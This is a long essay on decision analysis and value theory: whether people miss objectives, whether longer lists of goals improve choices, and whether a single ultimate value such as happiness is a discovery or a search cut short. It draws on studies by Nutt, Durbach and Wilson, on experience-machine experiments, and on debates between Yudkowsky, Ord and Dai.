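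Going by the published table, two executives picked at random would together have mentioned about 23 of the 39 objectives, and four would have mentioned about 31. For an organisation, asking three colleagues separately may be an easy way to find most of the objectives one person has missed. It is less clear that this would work for a personal decision, because a friend may have different objectives.

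Luczo later wrote to Keeney that the work had contributed to "guiding our decision making". But he had commissioned the work, and there was no similar company without a list to compare Seagate with.

### How managers' decisions turn out

Paul Nutt, a professor of management at Ohio State University, compared different ways of making decisions. *Surprising but true* (Nutt, 1999) draws on 356 decisions by managers in companies, public agencies and non-profit organisations in the United States and Canada, including new products, equipment purchases and reorganisations. For each decision, Nutt interviewed the person responsible and another informant about the steps they had taken. People familiar with the decision reported whether the organisation was using it, and did so again two years after it first took effect. By then, about half had failed, meaning they were no longer in full use.

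Nutt's sample includes both successes and failures, so it allows the comparison that the collections of diagnostic errors do not. He sorted the decisions by how managers had set their direction:

| How the manager began | Share of decisions | Still in full use after two years |
|---|---|---|
| With a ready-made idea | 37% | 42% |
| By analysing a problem | 26% | 44% |
| By setting an objective | 30% | 58% |
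| By showing that others performed better | 7% | 92% |

One manager who began with an idea ran an air-conditioner company. During an energy crisis, another firm offered the company a licence to sell its solar heat pump if it developed a missing part, the heat wheel. The company spent eight years looking for a suitable material for the wheel, without success, and gave up only when energy prices fell. According to Nutt, managers in this position become fixated on the idea and don't ask questions such as "How do we increase sales?" That question might have led the company to other products that didn't need a heat wheel.

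Nutt found that managers often skip this step because the desired result seems obvious or because they fear looking indecisive. Their superiors may also press them to announce a solution as soon as a problem appears. Baron similarly found that some people regard one-sided thinking as better thinking, but unlike them, these managers may be right about how others will judge them.

Decisions that began with an objective were 16 percentage points more likely to last than those that began with an idea. Given the number of cases, the true difference could plausibly be from about 3 to 29 points. The objectives may not have caused the difference, because managers with more time or more cooperative staff may find it easier both to set objectives and to get their decisions accepted.

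Lasting two years is also an imperfect measure of success. An organisation may keep a bad computer system because replacing it is expensive, while an organisation that quickly abandons a mistake is counted as having failed. Nutt does report that decisions in wider use tended to be rated more valuable. The cases may also have made managers look better than they were, because a top executive at each organisation suggested which decision to study. In *Why Decisions Fail*, a later book based on more than 400 decisions, Nutt warns that organisations tend to cover up failures when they can.

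Even if setting an objective helps, Nutt's comparison doesn't show that setting more objectives is better. His typical objectives are single aims, such as lower costs or a larger market share. In one case, an insurer demanded that a hospital reduce its charges, and the chief executive set a savings target and let each department decide how to meet it. Nutt would classify this case the same way whether or not anyone had asked what other goals the hospital had. His results are evidence against choosing a solution before thinking about any goals, which is a different mistake from thinking of some goals and stopping too soon.

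Nutt's 1998 paper *How Decision Makers Evaluate Alternatives and the Influence of Complexity* addresses the question more directly. It covers 317 strategic decisions and records how many criteria managers used to compare their options. Bond and colleagues cite it as showing that a wider set of criteria leads to better decisions and that firms often use too few. But Nutt mainly wanted to know which evaluation methods work best for simple and complex decisions, and he used the number of criteria as one of three measures of complexity. He observed decisions as they happened and did not assign managers to use more or fewer criteria, so firms that considered more may also have had better staff or more money for analysis, either of which could have improved the results.

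### No autopsy for a missing goal

No test can show which goals a person should have had, such as what a tenant should have wanted from an apartment, so researchers have mostly had to take people's word that an objective matters to them. Mistakes in diagnosis and visual search are easier to check. A doctor can sometimes learn of a wrong diagnosis from a later scan or an autopsy, and the researchers in the forest experiment knew where they had hidden each face.

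Experience is probably the nearest thing to a later test of whether someone left out an important goal. Bond and colleagues recommend trial periods, such as temporary jobs and rent-to-own housing, partly because they let people find out what they care about. But experience reveals some omissions much more clearly than others. A tenant bothered by traffic noise can easily identify the cause, but one who forgot to consider living near friends may feel lonely for a year and blame the new job. People also change, so if a tenant gets used to the noise, it is hard to say whether leaving it off the list was a mistake that stopped mattering or not a mistake at all.

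Learning when to stop searching for goals is therefore harder than learning when to stop searching an image. Radiologists can review the cancers they missed and find out how often they felt finished too soon, but someone who chooses a career or a home has few similar decisions to learn from and no reliable record of what they overlooked. Remedies are harder to test for the same reason. Researchers can judge a diagnostic checklist by whether doctors who use it make more correct diagnoses, but to judge a prompt that adds five objectives to someone's list, they have to find out whether the person then chooses differently and whether the new choice is better.

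## Whether a longer list of objectives improves the choice

Someone who remembers five more objectives may still choose the same option, in which case the longer list adds little but work. An incomplete list does harm only when it leads a person to choose a worse option than they would have with a complete list.

### When a missing objective changes the choice

Suppose someone is choosing between two jobs and scores each out of ten on pay and location, which matter equally to them. Job A scores 8 on pay and 6 on location, while job B scores 6 and 7, so A wins by 14 to 13. They then remember that they want to learn something at work, and that this matters as much as each of the other two. If A scores 3 on learning and B scores 7, B wins by 20 to 17, so forgetting about learning would have led them to the wrong job. But if A scores 7 on learning and B scores 5, A still wins, by 21 to 18, and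 forgetting about learning would not have changed their choice.

An omitted objective therefore matters when it favors a different option from the listed objectives and is important enough to outweigh them. In the version where B wins, A leads by 1 point on pay and location together, and B leads by 4 points on learning. Learning reverses the choice if it matters more than a quarter as much as each of the other two, so someone who cares about it less than that can forget it and still take the right job.

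The students in the listing experiments missed about half of their objectives. Such omissions would lead to fewer wrong choices when options that do well on the listed objectives also tend to do well on the missing ones. A rough estimate is possible for a choice between two options if the missing objectives matter as much in total as the listed ones and the differences between the options follow bell curves. If r is the correlation between the differences on the listed objectives and those on the missing ones, a person who considers only the listed objectives has a chance of arccos(√((1 + r)/2)) ÷ π of picking the worse option.

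| Missing objectives compared with listed ones | Chance of picking the worse option | Share of the full list's benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Run against them (r = −0.5) | 33% | 50% |
| Unrelated (r = 0) | 25% | 71% |
| Go along with them (r = 0.5) | 17% | 87% |

The last column shows how much of the improvement over a coin toss the person keeps when they use only half of the list. They keep most of it when the two sets of objectives are unrelated, partly because a short list leads to the wrong choice mainly when the options are nearly equal overall.

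The case in the first row may be the most common in real decisions. People soon discard a job that is worse than another in every way, and among the jobs that remain, higher pay often comes with a drawback. If the list of objectives leaves out that drawback, the job that looks best is also the most likely to have it.

### Simulated choices with objectives missing

Decision analysts have used computer simulations to study missing objectives since at least 1987, when F. Hutton Barron examined how leaving out objectives affects the choice of the best option. In these simulations, a researcher invents a decision maker with a complete set of objectives, ranks the options by all of them, then removes some of the objectives and checks how much the ranking changes.

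In *The treatment of uncertainty in multicriteria decision making*, Durbach (2003) simulated choices among 15 options with seven criteria (objectives). Each option's outcome depended on which of 50 possible futures occurred. Durbach removed one or two criteria, with less important ones more likely to be removed.

| | None missing | One missing | Two missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the best option is in the top three | 85% | 65% | 52% |
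| True rank of the chosen option (average) | 2.4 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| The same, for a careless decision maker | 5.5 | 5.7 | 5.8 |

Choosing at random would give an average rank of 8. The ranks are above 1 even with no criteria missing because the simulations included other faults, such as a crude estimate of how much each improvement was worth. With one criterion missing, the top-ranked option was truly the best less than 30% of the time.

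Durbach's set-up makes omissions look harmful because every option's underlying scores added up to the same total. An option that did well on six criteria would therefore tend to do badly on the seventh, as in the first row of the earlier table. Durbach fixed the total to exclude options that were worse than another on every criterion, since any method can reject those.

The careless decision maker in the last row judged options mainly by how they would do in the most likely future. Even with all seven criteria, this person chose worse than a careful one who used only five. A complete list helps little if the decision maker doesn't know how the options perform on it, so once the main objectives are on paper, an hour of checking facts may help more than an hour of looking for further objectives.

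Leaving out a criterion also worsened the choice more than small errors in how much weight each criterion was given, but less than larger errors did. Leaving out one criterion worsened the average true rank of the chosen option by 0.8 places. In separate simulations, errors of up to 0.05 in each weight worsened it by about 0.4 places, and errors of up to 0.10 worsened it by about 1.4. The average weight was 0.14 out of a total of 1.

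Durbach built on simulations by Stewart (1996), whose results were more reassuring. Stewart found that simple scoring came close to the ideal ranking as long as omissions and other faults were moderate and the analyst took enough care over how the value of an improvement changes with the level of performance. *Comparing the predictive validity of alternatively assessed multi-attribute preference models* (1996) reports that when relevant attributes were missing and people's answers contained errors, the quality of the predictions also depended on how the analyst asked people about their preferences.

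An objective can also be so minor that leaving it out hardly matters. Więckowski, Kołodziejczyk and Sałabun (2025), in *Assessing the impact of criteria removal on Multi-Criteria Decision-Making stability*, ran 900,000 simulated decisions with ten options each and removed the least important criterion first. This changed the ranking in 76% to 80% of cases with four criteria, but in only 32% to 37% with 12, depending on the scoring method. These figures overstate the harm because they count any change in the order, including a swap between the eighth and ninth options. When the ranking did change, it usually stayed very similar to the original.

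In all these simulations, the researchers fixed the full set of goals in advance. The results show how much leaving out a goal can worsen a choice, but not how often real people leave out a goal that would have changed their choice.

### Using objectives to find better options

A new objective can also suggest a new option. The job seeker who remembers that learning matters could ask the employer offering job A to pay for a course. If that raised A's score for learning from 3 to 7, A would total 21 to B's 20, and the job seeker would have a better job than either original offer.

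Siebert and Keeney tested whether objectives help people think of alternatives in four studies of decisions that mattered to the participants. People who used objectives as prompts came up with more and better alternatives. Another of their studies found that the alternatives people had overlooked were on average as good as those they had thought of, so the prompting was worthwhile.

These experiments are the most encouraging for anyone who recommends listing objectives, because they found an improvement in something that directly affects the choice. But they tested how people search for alternatives when prompted with objectives. They support using the objectives people already have more strongly than looking for more, since a tenth objective may prompt fewer new ideas than the third.

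Using an incomplete list of objectives to prompt ideas for options also has a risk. A job seeker who thinks only of pay and location will look for jobs that do better on those two, and may find ones that are worse for learning. The risk grows with the number of options searched, which is one reason to worry about powerful agents with a narrow goal.

### Deciding by one good reason

Some psychologists argue that people can often decide better by considering less. In 1996, Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein described a rule called Take The Best and illustrated it with the question of which of two German cities has more inhabitants. Someone following the rule starts with the most reliable clue, such as whether one of the cities is the national capital. If that clue favours one city, they choose that city and ignore the remaining clues; otherwise, they go on to the next most reliable clue.

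In 1999, Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested Take The Best on 20 real data sets, on subjects such as house prices and school drop-out rates. They used half of each data set to work out which clues were most reliable, then made predictions about the other half. The rule used 2.4 clues on average and was right 71% of the time. Multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the clues together, used 7.7 and was right 68% of the time.

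Regression had done slightly better on the data used to set up the two methods, by 77% to 75%. It lost its lead on new data because some of its weights fitted chance patterns in the old data. A rule that ignores most of the clues is less prone to this error.

Every test had a goal fixed beforehand and a right answer, such as the larger city. The clues were evidence about that answer, and ignoring one does little harm when the others point the same way. But an objective is something the person wants, so judging jobs by pay doesn't make up for forgetting about learning unless well-paid jobs also teach people more. The warning about weights still applies, because someone with 12 objectives has to judge how much each one matters and will probably misjudge several.

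Choosing by a single objective can still work if people know which of their objectives matter most. Suppose there are four objectives, ranked by importance, and an option either meets each one or doesn't. Option A meets the first and third, and option B meets the second and fourth. The running totals of objectives met are 1, 1, 2, 2 for A and 0, 1, 1, 2 for B. A never falls behind, so it is at least as good as B whatever the weights, provided that no objective outweighs one ranked above it. Someone who considered only the first objective would still have chosen correctly.

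But this rule only works if the most important objective is on the list. The MBA students who left out the objective they later ranked first would have decided by the wrong one, even if they had followed it perfectly.

### First ideas and second thoughts

People's first ideas are sometimes better than the ones they think of later. *Take The First*, a 2003 paper by the psychologists Joseph Johnson and Markus Raab, describes an experiment with 85 young handball players. The players watched videos of attacks that stopped at a crucial moment and named the first move that came to mind. They then had 45 seconds to think of other moves before choosing the best.

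In about 40% of cases, the players chose a different move from their first. Professional coaches rated the first ideas higher on average than both the later ideas and the players' final choices, so with more time the players had abandoned good moves.

*When to blink and when to think* describes a later study of 54 handball players, in which those who preferred intuition made faster and better choices than those who preferred deliberation. The expert players were also more intuitive, so experience could explain some of the difference.

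The handball players already knew the aim of an attack. They were searching only for options, in a familiar situation and after years of seeing within seconds whether a move had worked. People choosing a career have had no such practice. Their later ideas about objectives also don't seem much worse than their first ones, judging by the students' ratings in the internship experiment.

A 1991 experiment by the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler is a more direct challenge to listing objectives. They had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that experts had already rated for the magazine *Consumer Reports*. Some of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it. Their ratings had a correlation of only 0.11 with the experts', compared with 0.55 for the students who just tasted and rated the jams.

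In a second study, students chose college courses. Some analysed their reasons, while others considered every piece of information about every course. Both groups made choices that agreed less with expert opinion than the choices of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler suggested that looking for reasons can draw people's attention to criteria that don't matter much to them, while rating many features can make all the options seem about equally good.

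This second explanation suggests that a longer list can make the choice worse. With a long list, an apartment with noisy neighbours and eleven minor attractions may look about as good as a quiet one with fewer attractions, even to someone who will hate living in the noisy one.

Wilson and Schooler told students what to judge but not what makes a jam or a course good, so the students had to find their own criteria. That makes these studies more relevant to goal search than the handball experiment. But using experts as the standard assumes that everyone should want the same things from jam, and a student who cares more about texture than the experts do isn't making a mistake.

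A 1993 experiment by Wilson, Schooler and others avoided this problem by asking people how happy they were with their own choices. Students picked a poster to take home, some of them after writing down why they liked or disliked the posters. Those who gave reasons were more likely to choose a humorous poster over an art print, and were less satisfied with their choice a few weeks later. The experiment supports the earlier finding, although some of the same researchers ran it and choosing a poster is a minor decision.

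These participants all explained their reactions to options in front of them, whereas Keeney would have them list their objectives before looking at any. Explaining a reaction may favour reasons that are easy to put into words. It is easier to write that a poster is funny than to say why a painting is pleasant to live with. A list of objectives could have the same fault, with "good salary" on it and "the people there seemed kind" missing. If job A has the higher total but the person feels disappointed by the result, they may have left out something hard to describe, which is worth looking for before they trust or ignore the total.

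### How a long list can distort the choice

A longer list can also distort a decision by counting the same thing more than once. Suppose the job seeker who has listed pay, location and learning adds two objectives, "pay off my student loan" and "save for a house". Both depend on pay, so job A scores 8 on each and job B scores 6. B was ahead by 20 to 17, but A now leads by 33 to 32, although neither job has changed.

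This is the double counting Keeney warned about with the pipeline, and the job seeker can avoid it by listing either pay or the things the money is for. In the listing experiments, people got credit for adding objectives whether or not they overlapped. Some of those additions would have made a scoring exercise like this one less accurate.

Dividing an objective into parts has a similar effect. If the job seeker replaces "pay" with "salary", "bonus" and "paid travel", and gives each part as much weight as learning, A again wins by 33 to 32. Sharing the original weight of pay among the three parts would correct this, but people tend not to do so fully. Decision analysts call the resulting increase in weight "splitting bias".

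Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, reviewed 15 studies of how the arrangement of objectives affects their weights. Five focused on splitting bias, and all five found it. The bias has appeared even when researchers told people to avoid it.

One explanation, from *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, is that people start by giving every objective the same weight and then adjust too little. Suppose someone thinks that pay deserves a third of the total weight. If pay is one of three objectives on a list, equal weights already give it a third. If the list has five objectives and three of them are parts of pay, equal weights give pay three-fifths. Someone who moved only halfway back towards a third would end up giving pay 47%.

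Most of the experiments used students and hypothetical decisions, so Marttunen and colleagues also examined 61 real decisions about energy and the environment. How analysts had arranged the objectives again seemed to influence the weights substantially. But the researchers found no general tendency to weight objectives equally, and they cite studies of personal decisions, such as choosing a house, in which people gave a few objectives high weights and many others low weights. If most of the weight falls on a few objectives, leaving out one of the rest will rarely change the choice.

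Long lists also tend to include objectives on which the options barely differ. Many scoring methods give the best option 100 points on each objective and the worst 0. If one job has a 30-minute commute and the other has a 31-minute commute, the jobs score 100 and 0 for commuting. This does no harm if people give commuting almost no weight in this decision, but experiments show that they don't adjust their weights enough to the size of the difference. Someone who thinks of commuting as important in general may choose a job because its commute is one minute shorter.

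Means objectives can lead to worse choices even without double counting. *Preferences for Proxy Attributes* describes an experiment in which people weighed the cost of pollution control first against the amount of illness the pollution caused, and then against the level of emissions, an indirect measure of illness. Nearly everyone gave emissions too much weight, judging by their own answers about illness. In a simulated policy decision, this led to substantially worse choices. Both versions had two objectives, so the problem was which objectives people used rather than how many.

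### Listing widely, then pruning

Decision analysts respond to these problems by separating the search for objectives from the choice of which ones to use. They first list everything that might matter, then cut the list to a short set of fundamental objectives before anyone assigns weights. *Methods to inform the development of concise objectives hierarchies*, by Marttunen, Haag and colleagues, discusses several ways to shorten the list.

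One way to shorten a list of objectives is to draw a diagram of which objectives are means to others. On the job seeker's list, arrows would run from pay to the loan and the house, and the job seeker could then keep either pay or the loan and the house. Another way is to ask people how relevant each objective is to the decision. Analysts can also check whether two objectives rise and fall together across the options, which may mean that they measure the same thing. They can also check whether changing an objective's weight would alter the result.

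In the original job example, learning passes this last test if it could plausibly matter more than a quarter as much as pay. The job seeker can safely drop a pension that is identical in both jobs, because it fails the test no matter how important it is.

Shortening a list of objectives also has risks. Marttunen and colleagues warn that a merged objective may get less weight than its parts would have had separately, which is the reverse of splitting bias. A merged objective such as "quality of life" can also be too broad to score. In public decisions, people may object when an analyst removes something they care about, so it is sometimes better to keep an objective that makes no difference to the choice, to show that somebody considered it.

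Analysts who work on public decisions often complain that their lists of objectives are too long, even though studies have found that people miss half of their objectives. Marttunen and colleagues point out that the situations are different. The students were working alone on personal decisions, whereas an official planning a water system hears from engineers, ecologists and residents, each with detailed knowledge of one part of the problem. Some of them also add objectives to favour the plan they already support. A long list can therefore cover some concerns in great detail and still leave out others, if none of the participants hold them.

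The researchers tested their methods on data from two completed environmental decisions, without involving the people who had made them. The tests showed that the methods can identify objectives to cut, but not that people choose better with the shorter list. The argument for pruning depends mainly on the experiments on weights, and the argument for listing widely first depends on the evidence that people forget things that matter to them.

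The timing of pruning also matters. An objective on which today's options are equal may distinguish later ones, and two objectives that go together in every current option may not in a new one. The job seeker who dropped the pension should therefore keep the long list, to add the pension back to the comparison if a third employer makes an offer without one.

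## Whether a single ultimate value is a discovery or a search cut short

Asking why each objective matters can reduce a list of objectives to one. A job seeker who asks why pay, learning and kind colleagues matter may answer each time that they make life happier. If so, happiness is the only fundamental objective and the others are means to it. In philosophy, value monism is the view that only one thing is worth wanting for its own sake, and value pluralism is the view that several things are. The best-known monists are hedonists, who think the one thing is pleasure, or happiness in the sense of pleasant experience.

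Monists, who hold that there is only one ultimate value, may have correctly shortened the list of values as far as possible, but if they are wrong, they have left out most of what matters.

### Yudkowsky's charge

Yudkowsky thinks many people who arrive at a single value have just stopped looking. In *Fake Utility Functions* (2007), he describes people who believe they have found the one simple goal that would make a superintelligent AI safe. Someone might propose, for example, that the AI should maximise complexity. If Yudkowsky asks what would become of a mother's love for her children, they reply that the AI would see how complicated the relationship is and encourage it.

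Yudkowsky answers that an AI that really wanted complexity wouldn't stop at the family, because something else might be more complex. The person defending complexity stops there because they already want mothers to love their children, which makes this a case of motivated stopping. Someone who valued only complexity would say that a mother's love matters because it is complicated, and would lose interest in it if it became simpler. But people who recommend complexity because it would protect love apparently value love itself.

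On this account, people stop searching when they find an attractive principle and then explain every other value in its terms. Yudkowsky doubts that they try to prove themselves wrong: "Why would they be searching for possible objections to their lovely theory?" He gives no figures, though, and the people he describes, who have plans for a superintelligence, are probably not typical of people who believe in a single ultimate value.

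An earlier essay, *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, concerns happiness, the most popular single value. The futurist Greg Stock had told Yudkowsky that pills would one day provide more of the joy of scientific discovery than real science does. Yudkowsky said he would never take them, because he wants real discoveries as well as the joy of making them. He also points out that a hedonist has to show that happiness is the only result that matters, not just that it plays a part, or even the largest part, in every decision. For example, someone who takes a painkiller while writing may want to finish the essay and also want the headache gone for its own sake.

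One reader objected that Yudkowsky had himself stopped too soon: "Terminating your inquiry is not the same as having a terminal value." Someone who says that art simply matters may not have asked "why?" often enough, like the people who drafted pollution standards without asking what clean air was for. Monists can stop before noticing other values, but pluralists can also stop too early, before noticing what those values have in common. However, the reader then proposed treating happiness, by convention, as the final reason for every action, which makes monism true by definition and therefore no help in deciding whether to take the pill.

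### Promises and the experience machine

In *The Right and the Good*, the Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross (1930), the classic pluralist, counted pleasure, knowledge, virtue and justice as good in themselves. He also imagines being able to do equal amounts of good by keeping a promise or by helping someone to whom he had promised nothing. A person whose only principle was to do the most good would have no reason to prefer either, but Ross would keep the promise without hesitation.

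This example counts against a single rule of conduct more directly than against a single value. Ross's contemporary G. E. Moore thought many things were good but still judged actions by how much good they did. A hedonist can also reply that people who keep promises without recalculating are easier to trust, which makes everyone happier in the long run.

Robert Nozick's experience machine, a thought experiment from 1974, challenges hedonism, the view that pleasant experience is all that matters. The machine can give people any experience they like, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, unaware that it isn't real. If hedonism is right, it is hard to see why anyone would refuse to plug in, yet Nozick expected most people to refuse. Imagining the machine prompts people to search for other goals, because once one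 objective is fully met, they can notice what else they want.

Philosophers long treated Nozick's experience machine as a decisive refutation of hedonism, until some of them began testing how people respond to it. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) reports that 66 of 79 first-year students chose reality when given Nozick's scenario. Felipe De Brigard suspected that people prefer the life they already have, a tendency called status quo bias. In a 2010 study, he asked students to imagine learning that they had been in a machine all along, and varied what he told them about their real lives.

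Weijers tried to remove the status quo altogether by asking what would be best for a stranger called Boris, who had spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality, and had enjoyed the machine far more. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, kept Boris but made the two lives equally happy.

| Situation | Chose the machine |
|---|---|
| Living in reality, offered Nozick's machine | 16% |
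| Already in the machine; real life is in a maximum-security prison | 87% |
| Already in the machine; real life is a millionaire artist's in Monaco | 50% |
| Already in the machine; real life is nothing like the present one | 59% |
| Boris, much happier in the machine | 55% |
| Boris, equally happy either way | 10% |

De Brigard concluded that people want to keep the life they know, whether or not it is real, and *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) still defends that interpretation. His evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. He had only 24 students in each group and never gave them Nozick's own version, so the 16% comes from Weijers's students. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that only 13% chose reality when De Brigard reversed the scenario, but in that version real life meant prison, which few people would choose over a pleasant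 life.

*Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) also suggests that status quo bias is only part of the explanation. The rise from Nozick's scenario to Boris's was about 40 percentage points. Removing distractions, such as doubts about the machine, accounted for 16 points, and choosing for a stranger accounted for 12. Another 12 came from the change aimed most directly at the status quo, which was to have the stranger already have spent half their life in the machine and half outside it. Choosing for a stranger may also weaken the bias, so status quo bias could account for more than those last 12 points.

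Many people seem to refuse the machine because of their friends and family. In an online survey that Weijers reported in 2018, 42% of 140 Americans said they would accept a place in a machine. The figure was 68% among 101 others who were asked to imagine that their friends and family had all gone into their own machines. A pluralist can explain the difference by saying that friendship matters in itself and reality no longer offered it, while a hedonist can say that a world without friends is a miserable place to stay.

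In *Nozick's experience machine*, Hindriks and Douven (2018) replaced the machine with a pill, and the share of people who accepted rose from 29% to 53%. A person on the pill feels wonderful but still lives among real people and things. The increase is consistent with people caring about both pleasure and reality, since they give up less of reality by taking the pill than by entering the machine.

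Rowland's version comes closest to isolating reality, because both lives contain the same pleasure. Of 81 people, 73 chose the real life for Boris. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy dismisses the result because Rowland didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good, as a hedonist would want to. But people who thought so should have split about evenly between the two answers, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. Most said that reality matters in itself.

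A better objection is that Boris lost nothing by choosing reality. Someone who is 95% sure that only pleasure matters should still pick the real life, in case reality matters too. Rowland's result therefore shows that most people give reality some weight, but not that they would give up much happiness for it.

People who accept the machine aren't necessarily hedonists either, because it offers a whole life of apparent friendships and projects. Inglis (2021), in *The Universal pure pleasure machine*, offered people a machine that provides only pleasure and found that they widely rejected it. Together, the experiments suggest that most people want both pleasure and other things, and will trade one for the other. Lin (2015), in *How to Use the Experience Machine*, concludes that the machine gives some reason to reject hedonism but doesn't rule it out.

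### The case for one value

Yudkowsky's description of people who seize on a principle and stop searching does not fit the hedonist Henry Sidgwick. In *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick (1907) identifies the ultimate good with happiness only near the end of the third of four parts, after a long examination of ordinary moral rules. He considers whether virtue might be part of the ultimate good. He also grants that something valued as a means can also be an end, since eating and resting keep us alive and are also part of living.

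Sidgwick observes that nothing seems good apart from its relation to some consciousness. He says nobody would think it rational to create beauty in nature that no one could ever contemplate. Yudkowsky agrees, and says he wouldn't value a screensaver making beautiful pictures in a locked room. They disagree about whether knowledge or freedom adds anything to a life beyond the experiences that come with it. Sidgwick thinks the experience is enough, but Yudkowsky thinks the best things need both a real achievement and someone to enjoy it.

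Sidgwick defends happiness as the single ultimate value in two ways. He asks readers to consult their own judgment after careful reflection, and he compares what people ordinarily praise with the happiness it produces. He argues that common sense commends knowledge, art and other ideals roughly in proportion to that happiness. For instance, people who defend research with no obvious use often say that similar research has turned out to be useful before. If these things were good in themselves, it would be a strange coincidence for their reputation to follow their usefulness so closely.

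Hedonists can also explain why so many means to pleasure look like ends in themselves. People who constantly ask whether they are enjoying themselves tend to enjoy themselves less, so a scientist gets more pleasure by becoming absorbed in the problem. A hedonist should therefore expect happy people to want knowledge and friendship for their own sake, and to recoil from a machine that offers neither.

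Some hedonists go further and claim that the desire for pleasure lies behind every other desire, including the desire to stay in reality. The evidence is less favourable to this claim. *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* (2011) describes mice with raised dopamine levels that worked harder for sweet food but showed no more sign of liking it when they got it. If an animal can want something more without enjoying it more, people may want things for reasons other than pleasure. But this evidence concerns motivation, and pleasure could still be the only thing that makes a life go well.

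The philosopher Toby Ord made this distinction in the comments on *Fake Utility Functions*. Ord, who is sympathetic to hedonism but not certain of it, said Yudkowsky had shown only that people don't aim solely at happiness, which few utilitarians deny. He argued that what someone values may not be good for them. His example was a person with a brain malfunction who sincerely tries to have less happiness, less knowledge and fewer friends, and whose life gets worse as they get what they value.

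Yudkowsky replied that he has no reason to believe someone who tells him that only happiness is good for him if he doesn't strive only for happiness, consciously or unconsciously, and objects on reflection to rewiring his brain to enjoy imaginary discoveries. Ord thought neither of them had yet offered a real argument about what is good. This is fair, but hedonists still need a reason to trust their judgment that only happiness counts over Yudkowsky's judgment that discoveries count too.

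For monists, that reason is usually that long lists of intuitions are unreliable. Yudkowsky's example is the laws against oral sex, where lawmakers would have done better to care only about whether people were happy. Another example is Ross's view that virtue always outranks pleasure, which seems to mean that a slight gain in virtue would be worth any loss of happiness. One of Yudkowsky's readers recommends compressing one's morality into as few values as possible and looking closely at the cases where the short version gives a different answer. The reader finds that the original morality is often what needs to change.

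The machine experiments contain mistakes of this kind. Philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who defend hedonism, argue that people rate the real life higher because someone living it can help others, which is a moral advantage rather than a benefit to that person. Rowland told participants to ignore effects on others, but people don't always follow such instructions. In a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, among those who chose reality, 46% of philosophers and 39% of other people had disregarded or embellished part of the scenario.

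### Wei Dai's question

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophy, asked on the forum LessWrong why anyone should expect human values to be complicated. Yudkowsky had answered that evolution gave people many separate desires, such as love for their children, and that these don't reduce to one another. Dai accepted this as an account of how people behave now. But if a person's real values are the ones they would still endorse after thorough reflection, many present desires may turn out to be mere habits, and we can't tell from evolution how many would be left.

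Another writer asked whether Dai would really give up boredom, which stops people from wanting to enjoy the same thing forever. Dai thought he might. When he examined his dislike of an easy, repetitive future, he suspected it came from wanting to look like someone who enjoys a challenge, and he didn't want to base his values on that. The other writer concluded that they might both reflect carefully and still end up with very different values, because Dai would start by questioning complicated values and he would start by protecting them.

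A second reply was that simplicity is improbable from the outset. Very few of the goals a mind could have are simple, and the brain holds an enormous amount of detail, so expecting all of it to amount to one goal is like expecting the air in a room to gather in a corner. Dai answered that some of the detail is plainly irrelevant. Nobody thinks involuntary swearing or a weakness for gambling reveals a person's deepest values, so anyone who thinks most of the detail matters needs a separate argument. Neither side had an argument that would persuade the other, and the burden of proof seems to fall on whoever is more certain.

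The most practical reply was that even hedonism is complicated to define. A hedonist has to say what counts as a pleasure, whether a computer that stores a larger number for "pleasure" has more of it, and whether to maximise the total or the average. Utilitarians have worked on such questions for decades without agreeing. Dai pointed out that this is a different kind of complexity, because a precise definition of pleasure could run to many pages without giving love or knowledge any value of its own. Still, someone who says that only happiness matters has these questions left to answer.

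### Telling a discovery from an early stop

A person can reach a simple conclusion after a long search, as Sidgwick did. Also, how someone came to a belief doesn't settle whether it is true. If one person adopts hedonism after reading half a book and another after twenty years of study, they are either both right or both wrong. Yudkowsky's charge is a reason to give the first person's opinion little weight, but it is not an argument against hedonism.

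A long search doesn't guarantee the right answer either. In *Common Themes* (2014), Thomas Hurka describes a group of British moral philosophers that included Sidgwick, Moore and Ross. Sidgwick thought that pleasure was the only intrinsic good, while the others recognised several. They had similar training and read one another's work, so at least some of them were wrong despite searching carefully.

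Whether the person looked for counterexamples is better evidence of an early stop. Yudkowsky warns that people can appear to do this while raising only the objections they already know how to answer. A monist who has really looked should be able to describe the case that troubles them most and say what would have changed their mind. Sidgwick passes this test better than most, because he states the view that truth, beauty and freedom might be preferable to happiness before arguing against it.

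It also matters whether the single value predicts choices it wasn't designed to explain. Suppose a woman believes she values honesty only because it makes people happier. A dying man asks her whether his son ever forgave him. The son didn't, and nobody would find out if she lied. Her theory implies that she should lie. If she would tell the truth here and in similar cases, either honesty belongs on her list of ultimate values or she has reason to change her behaviour.

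This test is fair to the monist because it uses new choices, and a long list of values can match someone's past choices by accident. If happiness alone predicted the woman's new choices as well as a list of six values did, that would be good evidence that the other five were means to happiness. But she has to define happiness in advance. If she tells the truth and only then decides that lying would have made her unhappy in some way she hadn't noticed, her theory can fit any choice and so can't be used to predict what she'll do.

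Hedonism does badly on this test as a description of what most people want. It predicts that Rowland's participants would split evenly, but nine in ten chose reality. Ord would point out that these people could all be mistaken about what is good for them. But by their own standards, most people who listed only happiness would be leaving something out.

Someone who is unsure whether happiness is the only value can keep other values on the list for now. If those are only means to happiness, keeping them risks some double counting, but if they matter in themselves, dropping them could be a much worse mistake. Ord reasons similarly. He finds it plausible that only happiness ultimately matters, but would have "strong reservations" about making it an AI's goal because of what would follow if he were wrong.

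## What happens when an agent optimises an incomplete objective

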